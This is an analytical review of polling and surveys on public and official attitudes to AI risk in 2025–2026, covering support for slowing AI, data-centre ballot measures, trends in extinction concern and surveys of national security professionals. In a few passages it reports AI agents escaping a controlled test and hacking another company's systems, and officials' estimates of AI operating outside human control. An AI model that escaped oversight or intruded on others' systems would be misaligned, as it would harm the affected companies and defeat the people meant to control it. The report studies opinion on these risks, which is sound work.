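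| Poll | What respondents chose between | More cautious | Less cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | Pausing or continuing | 48% | 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Whether slowing down is good or bad | 55% | 13% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop, slow down, same pace or faster | 77% (stop or slow down) | 19% (same pace or faster) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Safe development or staying ahead of the world | 73% | 23% |
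| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development or rapid development to stay ahead | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |

People therefore still support caution when a question mentions competition. But most people told CBS that the US must develop AI faster than China, and 69% told Quinnipiac that staying ahead of China mattered. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) points out that it is unclear how those people would rank competition with China against safety. Many clearly want both, and so far pollsters have mostly not asked them to choose. A respondent can pick "safely and responsibly" while assuming that the US will stay ahead.

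Pollsters could test support for a slowdown by asking whether people would still want one if China took the lead in military AI or their retirement savings fell. Support would probably drop, though nobody can say how far. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, made a similar point about universal basic income, which voters say they would support if AI caused mass unemployment. Their answers depend on what they think the policy means, and most have not thought it through.

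### AI as a reason for voting in the midterms

The economy mattered far more than AI in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. When the exit poll asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list, they ranked the economy first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). In its account of how Democrats won, CBS News (2026) attributes the result to prices, personal finances and a rejection of Trump, including his tariffs, his immigration policy and the war.

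More voters counted AI as important when they rated each possible reason for their vote separately. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

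The two reports probably do not confirm each other. Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026) explains that the research firm SSRS conducted exit polls for a group of large media organisations, so the networks may well be describing the same interviews. They also describe the subject differently, NBC as "AI and data centers" and CBS as "AI data centers". Someone angry about an electricity bill, a truck driver worried about his job and a person who expects human extinction could all have called AI and data centres a major factor.

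Rating questions can also inflate an issue's importance, because a voter can call everything a major factor. Nearly nine in ten said the cost of living was one, and about as many said the same of government corruption. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among the three issues that mattered most to voters, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). The staff underestimated how often AI would come up, but they seem to have been right to leave it out of the top three.

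Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, accepts that AI was not a top-three issue but calls it "maybe the fourth or fifth most significant driver" of the backlash against Republicans. He may be right, but the exit polls don't show it. An issue changes the result only if it changes how people vote or whether they turn out, and opposition to data centres was common in both parties. CBS found that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, but so did most voters unhappy about the economy, and these were often the same people. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

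AI featured in campaigns mostly through the issue of data centres. CBS names Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, among the candidates who made data centres central to their campaigns. Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Amy Acton, the new governor of Ohio, supported a statewide moratorium on building them, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Before the election, Bloomberg reported in an article carried by Claims Journal that fears of job losses had also helped to make AI a key issue, and that many candidates in both parties were running against its expansion. The exit-poll figures do not show how much jobs contributed.

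### Local votes on data centres

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November, and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for large industrial projects. Many of the margins were wide. In Granville, Ohio, for example, more than 82% voted to ban all data centres from the village.

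The National Law Review describes many of these measures as limited. Some apply only to data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, and others last only for a fixed period, such as 180 days. Some accounts overstate what the measures do. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), for example, says that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. The places that voted were not typical of the country. Citizens had started more than half of the measures, often because a developer had announced a project nearby. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, where a developer had proposed a $900 million centre, residents had to collect more signatures in the last hours before the deadline and qualified with 17 to spare.

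National polls suggest that the opposition is nevertheless widespread. In May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all respondents were strongly opposed, according to Jones (2026), *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Quinnipiac recorded 65% opposition in March and 72% in September.

Voters' reasons were mainly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control. Jamil Davis, who canvassed door to door in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. People can have these concerns without any opinion about superintelligence. Views of AI in general did play some part. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre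 nearby.

The votes are the best evidence for Jain and Yank-Jacobs's explanation. A data centre is close and noisy, and its effect shows up on a monthly bill. People turned out to vote against it even though technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group that Capital B cites. But the idea that powerlessness holds people back predicts the same result, because a ballot measure gives residents a direct say that they lack over what an AI company trains.

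Senator Bernie Sanders drew a much broader conclusion in a statement on 2 December, published by NDTV Profit. He said that opposition to AI had become a major issue "in campaign after campaign", and that voters in 46 out of 47 communities had chosen to halt or limit data centres. He argued that Congress should listen to the public, pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The first claim is roughly right if opposition to data centres counts as opposition to AI. The second matches a tally by Ballotpedia, an online guide to American elections, but *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) explains that the tally covers ballots from all of 2026, not only the midterms.

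Sanders's conclusion needs other evidence, because if a town limits data centres, the next one may be built in another county, where it can train the same models. If enough towns did the same, AI companies would find it harder to expand, and some voters may have wanted that. But Congress cannot tell from a vote against a data centre in Sunbury, Ohio, whether the voter wanted a ban on superintelligence or a lower electricity bill. The polls on slowing down AI and on safety standards support his conclusion much better, though they do not show how many people would change their vote over the issue.

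## When has public attention risen and fallen, and what moved it?

Between December 2022 and August 2026, the share of respondents in one American survey who named AI unprompted as a likely cause of human extinction rose from 7% to 34%. When people were asked directly about extinction, by contrast, concern was high in 2023, had fallen by the end of 2024 and then recovered. Pollsters can track such changes only by repeating a question in the same words, and Our World in Data, a website that compiles long-run statistics, describes comparable series on AI as rare.

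### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to reduce existential risk by informing the public, asks people to list "three events, in order of probability" that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts respondents as aware of the risk if AI appears anywhere in their list. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. For each survey, it recruits 300 American adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

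Samples of 300 are small. The margin of error for a change between two of them is 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/300 + p₂(1 − p₂)/300], where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares.

| Period | Share naming AI | Change | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | 7% to 12% | 5 points | 4.7 points |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | 12% to 15% | 3 points | 5.5 points |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 15% to 24% | 9 points | 6.3 points |
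| December 2025 to August 2026 | 24% to 34% | 10 points | 7.2 points |

The two latest rises are clearly larger than chance would explain, while the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be noise. The earliest rise is borderline. The published percentages correspond to 21 and 36 people, but counts of 22 and 35 would round to the same percentages and put the change within the margin of error. But from December 2022 to April 2024 the share roughly doubled, and that eight-point rise is well outside the margin of about five points.

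The Observatory suggests more tentatively that awareness grew faster in 2026 than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as after the launch of ChatGPT. It estimates growth of about 1.25 points a month in both early 2023 and the latest period, compared with 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025. But the difference of 0.8 points a month is smaller than its margin of error of about 1.1 points, so although awareness has clearly risen, its growth may not have sped up.

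The trend is also more reliable than the level. The Observatory calls its method rough and does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself, because some participants do not take the questions seriously. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that the Observatory's figures are too high for the country as a whole. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 US citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 16% picked robots or AI. Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's respondents named AI without being shown a list. Part of the gap may exist because YouGov's list drew some people towards asteroids or volcanoes, but Prolific's users probably also know more about AI than most Americans. Some may paste the question into a chatbot, which could well name AI. If more people do this now than in 2022, the trend is inflated too.

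A larger sample would help, but somebody has to read and sort every written answer. Rethink Priorities considered adding the Observatory's question to its large Pulse survey and decided it would take too much time and money.

### The dip of 2024

YouGov has repeated its question about AI ending the human race several times since 3 April 2023, when 46% of Americans were concerned. YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% in a poll taken around the start of December 2024. The figure was 37% in March 2025, but YouGov (2025) found it had returned to 43% by the end of June.

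The fall from 43% to 36% exceeds the margin of error of about five points for a change between those polls. The recovery between March and June 2025 is just large enough to distinguish from sampling error. Gallup (2026) recorded a similar dip with a broader question. The share of Americans who believed AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

But unease about AI in daily life stayed high. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years. So some people stopped expecting the worst in 2024, but people did not become generally relaxed about AI.

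The Observatory's surveys show no fall, but they could not have detected this one because none ran between April 2024 and December 2025, when YouGov measured its lowest figures. Otto, reporting the December 2025 result for the Observatory, concluded that awareness was "robustly rising". Awareness was certainly higher than 20 months earlier, but it may have fallen in between.

There is much less evidence about news coverage and internet searches. The Observatory counted seven articles on existential risk and AI in the Dutch national press in 2021, not including two that it had placed itself. Without similar counts for later years, the claim that the press lost interest in 2024 is only an impression.

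*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even around the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. It also reports that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when a teenager's suicide and his conversations with a chatbot received heavy news coverage. Searches for both terms were so low in 2023 that these data cannot show a fall in 2024. The data may also miss a good deal of interest, since people who worry about extinction could search for many other phrases.

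### Warnings and events

The most prominent early warnings came in 2014 and 2015. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk made similar remarks. These warnings seem to have had little effect on public opinion. Since 2016, YouGov has asked people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, and 7% did in February 2022.

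By mid-2023 the British figure had reached 17%, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). AI was the only cause on the list that gained support in those 15 months. Yet Britons were no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, and only around one in ten did. Many people seem to have added AI to the possible causes of extinction without thinking extinction more likely. The share who wanted the government to have realistic contingency plans for threats from AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023.

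Famous people warned about extinction from AI in both 2014–2015 and 2023, but most of the public had no experience of a capable AI system in the earlier period, while in 2023 they could try ChatGPT. Between November 2022 and May 2023 people also heard about the open letter that called for a six-month pause and the statement on extinction from AI company leaders, so polls can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. But the earlier warnings, made before the public had such a product, had little effect.

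Prominent people had also changed their minds. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists an article in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed Musk's fears because Musk was not a computer scientist. It also lists a 2023 article in which Schmidt warned that AI could kill or harm "many, many people".

The table pairs the main events with the closest measurements before and after them.

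| Events | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, pause letter, statement on extinction (November 2022 to May 2023) | 7% of Britons pick AI as a cause of extinction (February 2022) | 17% (mid-2023) |
| Statement on extinction, Bletchley summit (May to November 2023) | 46% of Americans concerned that AI will end the human race (April 2023) | 43% (November 2023) |
| Governments turn towards competitiveness (early 2025) | 36% concerned (December 2024) | 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
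| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, statement on superintelligence (September and October 2025) | 15% name AI unprompted (April 2024) | 24% (December 2025) |
| AI agent incidents, letter from AI company staff (July 2026) | 24% name AI unprompted (December 2025) | 34% (August 2026) |
| Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay (September 2026) | 36% of Americans think AI is bad for society (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

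The Bletchley summit of November 2023, where governments met to discuss the safety of frontier models, did not noticeably raise concern in the United States. When YouGov polled Americans less than three weeks later, concern was slightly lower than in April. The April level may have been unusually high, however, because that poll came only 12 days after the pause letter.

The dip in concern more likely came from people using chatbots for two years without any disaster than from politicians talking less about safety and more about competitiveness in 2024 and early 2025, though the polls cannot confirm this. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and the same month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But YouGov had already measured its lowest figure the winter before, when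 Joe Biden was still president, and concern recovered while the new administration was pressing for faster development.

The recovery was part of a wider rise in pessimism about AI. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% to 47% between December 2024 and June 2025. This was before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 and before the October statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The book and the statement may have helped raise the Observatory's figure to 24% that December, but its previous survey was 20 months earlier, so many other events could also have contributed.

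According to the Observatory, faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer" of 2026 caused the rise to 34%. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. At the end of that month, more than 1,200 employees of the large American AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, a call for international coordination to slow the most advanced systems, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, a French news article. The explanation is plausible, and only eight months separated the two surveys this time, but some of the increase may have come before July.

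The September warnings cannot have contributed, because the survey came first. Coxon resigned on 8 September, and on 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. On 14 September, Trump posted that the risk of extinction from AI was a "hoax".

Most Americans followed the news of the calls for a slowdown, but there is little sign so far that the calls changed many minds within the month. The Straits Times reports that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. That was the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but the three-point rise is within the margin of error. Many people who were open to the warnings may already have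 agreed with them, which could also explain why the majority who said AI was developing too fast stayed stable.

In Britain, almost one in four people told the polling firm Opinium that they had cut down on AI or stopped using it because of "doomsday" warnings. The vast majority of them had only cut down, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. People are poor judges of why they change their habits, so usage records would be better evidence than their answers.

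Public First's September poll for Politico covered the United States, France and four other countries. In France, 62% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, nearly the same as the 63% in the United States. Clubic reports that noticeably fewer Germans and Spaniards agreed. The French result shows that the belief is not limited to Americans, but only an earlier poll with the same question could show how much of it was new.

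### Liberals and conservatives move apart

In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was practically unchanged among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Pew Research Center found a similar division when it asked about AI in daily life. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 46% in 2023 to 56% in June 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 59% to 49%. The national figure was 52% in both years. Concern rose by 18 points among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 among conservative Republicans, but it did not change significantly among moderates in either party.

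Trump's "hoax" post cannot have caused the division between the parties, which Pew had measured three months earlier. Democrats and Republicans were level in Pew's 2025 survey, the first after Trump returned to office. Perhaps many Americans judge AI partly by who governs it, and from 2025 that was a president who embraced the industry. The division may not be specific to AI. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

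The one difference between the two series is that conservatives became less uneasy about AI in daily life but no less concerned that it could end humanity. Some may have come to like AI products without changing their view of the long-term danger.

### Experiments on what changes minds

None of these series can isolate the effect of a single warning, because too many things happened at once. Experiments can measure that effect, at least in people who have just read a warning.

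The Observatory has tested real news items on American and Dutch participants, who rated their concern about existential risk from AI on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after reading an article or watching a video. Average concern rose by about 1.3 points after items from CNBC and Time, 0.9 points after a Fox News article and 0.7 points after a Fox News video. An item from The Economist raised the median by more than 2.5 points. The Observatory attributes these differences to reputable outlets being more persuasive, but the items also differed in content and length.

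These are large effects for a single news item, and they are probably overestimates. Everyone in each test saw the same item, so no control group read about something else. Participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find, and some may have raised their second rating to please them. A higher rating soon after reading also doesn't mean that a person will still be more concerned a month later.

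YouGov ran a better-designed test of the pause letter in April 2023. It randomly divided 1,000 people into three groups and asked each whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% in the group that was asked only this question, and 61% in the group that first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It was 60% in the third group, which also read the critics' reply that the letter exaggerated the risks. With about 333 people in each group, differences of this size could be due to chance. The one-sentence summary of the letter therefore had at most a modest effect on support, and the critics' reply had hardly any.

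YouGov's first April poll used the same wording about the technology leaders and found 69% support, eight points more than the second poll found about a week later. Some of the letter's influence may have worn off by then, but the two polls also asked different questions beforehand, which could explain the gap.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of the 2023 warnings argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination by automated systems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* lists several articles that make this case, including "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

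In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms.

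YouGov's polls fit this finding. While concern about the end of the human race rose in the spring of 2025, the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio) rose from 58% to 63%, and the share very concerned about dependence on technology rose from 45% to 50%. People can evidently worry about both kinds of danger, and one worry may even increase the other.

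The experiments on newspaper readers cannot settle the whole argument, because they do not test how legislatures divide their limited time or how research funders divide their limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can leave out documented harms. A minister who spends a year planning a summit on loss of control may well neglect benefit claimants whom an algorithm has wrongly accused of fraud, even if every voter cares about both problems.

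### Do concrete harms mobilise people better?

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risk. They and their colleagues argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They reason that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about an event unlike anything in their own lives.

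In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, inequality and mental health scored poorly, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

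With nearly 16,000 sets of choices, sampling error is a minor problem, and the wording of the messages matters more. A single unpopular message lowered the average for mental health, and the score for existential risk likewise depends on just three sentences. The test also didn't require anyone to sign a petition, and it only ranked the themes. One theme has to come last, even if all six would persuade people to sign.

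The team's focus groups also suggest that a message can be compelling without leading to political action. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The local votes on data centres fit Trippenbach and colleagues' general idea, but people who mobilise over jobs will mostly demand policies on jobs. The team expects such pressure to produce laws that also reduce the larger risks, though its experiment did not test this. A government could satisfy worried workers with retraining grants without regulating frontier models.

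The paper also says there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. That claim was already doubtful when the paper appeared in November 2025, because YouGov had recorded a rise in concern that June, and the Observatory's next two surveys make it more doubtful. The paper's psychological argument, that people find it hard to care about an event without precedent, may be sounder. If it is right, news that real AI agents had escaped a test should have made the danger easier to imagine than another open letter would have. The Observatory's figure for August 2026 is consistent with that. Repeating the message test with a sentence about the escaped agents would show whether existential risk still ranks last.

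## What do surveys of legislators and officials find?

Pollsters have asked legislators and officials about AI far less often than they have asked the public, and less often still about extinction. No known survey has asked about extinction risk among a representative sample of any national legislature, or among US state legislators, European officials or civil servants. No interview study on the subject is known either. Such surveys and studies may well exist, for example privately or in languages other than English. The Punchbowl News survey of senior congressional staff found that few expected AI to be a top issue for voters, but this does not show whether the staff themselves consider AI dangerous.

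The best evidence comes from two American surveys, one of local officials and one of national security professionals. Only the second asked about extinction.

### Local officials in the United States

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys people in American local government, chose the officials at random. Busy or uninterested officials could still ignore the invitation, so those who replied may have been unusually interested in AI.

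The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also to help innovation and infrastructure. Many felt they didn't know enough about AI to make decisions about it. Some of the exact figures are uncertain because the paper's summary and results section give different numbers. On mental health, for example, the paper gives both 63% and 49%.

Support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. In samples of this size, chance could explain a change of about six points, so the 18-point rise is almost certainly real. Democrats supported regulation more strongly, but Republicans moved towards majority support between the two waves. ChatGPT came out in the same period, and its effect can't be separated from the effect of warnings about AI in this survey.

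The survey provides little evidence about how officials view severe long-term risks, because it included no questions about extinction or loss of control. The closest questions were about war between great powers and AI's overall effect up to 2100. An official who expects the overall effect to be bad could be thinking of unemployment or dictatorship rather than extinction.

Suitable questions about extinction already existed, as Rethink Priorities had asked the public about it only weeks before the second wave. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that in July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This figure does not measure the same thing as the 74% support for regulation among local officials, since a county commissioner can want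 rules on facial recognition while dismissing the risk of extinction.

In 2025 and 2026, after officials had given all of these answers, Trump came out against slowing AI down, which may have changed the minds of some Republican officials, and many local governments had to deal with proposals for data centres. The 74% is therefore not a reliable measure of what local officials think today.

### National security professionals

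Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026 (*AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). The Institute recruited participants through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. About a third of the 350 people it invited took part, and it offered each participant $150.

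Of the 111 respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, and they had a median of ten years' experience there. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Of those with government experience, 17% had worked for Congress. That is about 16 people, including staff and employees of its support agencies, so the survey can't show what members of Congress think.

Some 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their current job, so they were not typical national security officials either. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably over-represents people who consider AI an important issue. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive called the report a "high-quality snapshot" of the fears and expectations behind AI policy discussions. That is fair for people who already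 take part in those discussions, but an average Pentagon official might answer quite differently.

When respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, 51% included automated disinformation, and 39% included "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems". The last of these is close to the gradual loss of influence described at the start. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

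Survey respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Most respondents expected AI to advance quickly, and the median guess for when AI systems would reach human-level intelligence in all domains was 2032. Respondents split evenly, 39% to 39%, on whether reliable warning signs would come first, and some wrote that the government has no procedure for acting on a warning.

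The Institute for Security and Technology's publicity overstates the result on loss of control. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), says that 33% of respondents "expected that scenario", but 33% was the median probability respondents gave. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control. But with a median of 33%, at least half of them thought this would probably not happen.

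The press release also describes a loss of control that people have "no way" to reverse, but the main report's description of the question doesn't include that condition. An AI agent that escaped for a weekend before engineers shut it down would fit only the report's description.

Respondents gave lower probabilities when the question involved deaths. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe before 2050 in which AI kills more than 10 million people, and 26% saw at least a 10% chance. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years at less than 1%.

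Many of these professionals therefore think AI could well escape human control within a decade but is very unlikely to kill everyone within five decades. Some may expect people to regain control, or may be thinking of only a few systems escaping. Others may fear a future in which people survive but no longer hold power, which a question about extinction doesn't cover.

The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked another company. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that the summer's incidents would surely have influenced the results. The incidents probably would have raised the estimates for loss of control, but only a second survey could show by how much.

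### The risk they expect and the risk they accept

The Institute asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. It wanted a limit comparable to the one the physicist Arthur Compton had to set in 1942, when he decided how large a chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable in building an atomic bomb. The largest group of respondents, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Another 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

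The researchers then compared each person's limit with their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe before 2050. Both answers were ranges, such as "1% to under 5%", and only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a usable answer to both questions. The headcounts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
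|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No usable answer to one or both questions | 55 | – | 50% |

The survey's best-known result, that 61% (34 people) put the risk at or above their own limit, combines the first two rows. According to one heading in the report, most experts place the risk above their limit, but only 45% of the 56 clearly did. The other nine chose the same range for their estimate and their limit, so their estimates could be above or below their limits. For example, someone who estimates the risk at 1% and would accept 4% gives the same range twice, although the estimate is well below the limit.

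Even if the 56 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 61% would be about 13 points. A bigger problem is that half of the respondents would not name a limit. Some of them may reject trading lives for an economic advantage, in which case any risk would be too high for them. Others may have had no opinion.

The two questions also measure different things. The estimate covers a catastrophe caused by AI anywhere in the world, while the limit is the risk someone would accept in exchange for leadership in AI. Suppose an official puts the risk at 10%, would accept only 1%, and believes that China will build the same systems whatever the United States does. This official would be among the 61%, yet may still want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible, because slowing down would give up the benefits without removing the danger.

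The answers about speed fit that possibility. Asked to choose between speed and safety, 38% preferred a balance, 32% leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29% did the same for speed. The comparison with respondents' own limits is good evidence that many of them are uneasy about the risk, but it doesn't show that they want AI development to stop.

The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, has a strong position on the subject. It hosts the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, and its head of AI and national security, Hamza Chaudhry, said the survey should be a "wake up call for policymakers". When the project began, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* listed a catastrophic loss of control among the topics to study.

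Sponsorship can influence which questions a survey asks and which answers its press release includes. It seems less likely to have distorted the answers here, because the report describes its methods in detail and includes results that don't help the sponsor's case, such as the low estimates for extinction. The survey of local officials also had a funder interested in existential risk, the Long-Term Future Fund, and it didn't ask about extinction.

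### Comparison with the public and AI researchers

The national security professionals seem much less worried about extinction than the public is. A majority put the chance below 1% over 50 years, while the median American in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll put the chance by 2100 near 15%. The longer period in the public poll explains some of that gap, and the answer format probably explains more. When the options are ranges that start below 1%, respondents are more likely to see very small numbers as reasonable. People who deal with nuclear weapons or pandemics may also be more used to thinking in such numbers.

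AI researchers gave a median of 10% in the AI Impacts survey, but their question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment. The professionals might have given an estimate closer to 10% if asked the same question.

Like the public and AI researchers, the professionals put misuse ahead of loss of control. The question asked about threats to national security, which may have led them to think of foreign enemies and therefore of misuse.

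The public and the professionals differ most clearly on the pace of development. Most of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, while the professionals split almost evenly, as AI researchers had in December 2024. Professionals and researchers know more about AI than most people, but many of them also have careers that depend on it or have spent years thinking about competition with China. The professionals were also choosing between speed, safety and a balance of the two, and the balanced option probably attracted people who would otherwise have leaned one way.

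Some results suggest that the professionals support international action but doubt how well it would work. In the survey, 61% said the United States should pursue arms control agreements on weapons that use AI. Yet respondents rated international coordination the least effective of the measures against catastrophic risk, well behind testing models and building in technical safeguards.

### Members of the British Parliament

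YouGov has surveyed members of the British Parliament for Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy and advocacy. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% of MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt that they understood what it meant for citizens and society, which suggests that many MPs, like the American local officials, felt poorly informed.

In a separate Appraise survey, a representative sample of more than 100 MPs said which uses of AI they trust. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* reports that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. With 100 respondents from a house of 650, the margin of error is about nine points, so such a survey can detect large majorities but not small changes.

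These headline results show that a pollster can reach a representative sample of a national legislature, but they don't cover extinction. If YouGov asked MPs the same question about the end of the human race that it has asked the American public, the answers would be more useful than most of the evidence now available.

The number of politicians who sign public appeals is no substitute for a survey. MLex's *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* reports that over 100 UK lawmakers have backed a campaign for binding rules on frontier AI. ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants to prevent superintelligence, runs the campaign. Its staff brief parliamentarians individually on extinction risk and then ask for their public support. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* examines this method.

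The two houses of Parliament have roughly 1,400 members, so the supporters are a small minority. Many of the others may never have been briefed, and their silence does not mean they disagree. A member can also sign because binding rules seem sensible, without believing AI might kill everyone.

Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, reported a poll in which the British public wanted much stricter rules than their government did. Individual MPs may be closer to the public than government policy is, because policy depends on party discipline and the wish for investment as well as on personal belief.

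### Anonymous answers and public statements

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept their respondents' answers confidential. The Institute's press release contrasts a strong anonymous consensus for mandatory regulation with the lack of public calls for it. The contrast is weaker than it sounds because the consensus comes from the 42 people who completed the optional section on cybersecurity. Of those, 39 (93%) supported mandatory rules for cyber risks from AI, but the question was not about extinction.

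Officials' public silence also has ordinary explanations. Serving officials usually cannot campaign for a policy their administration opposes. Retired officials have more freedom, but some now work for companies that sell to the government or build AI.

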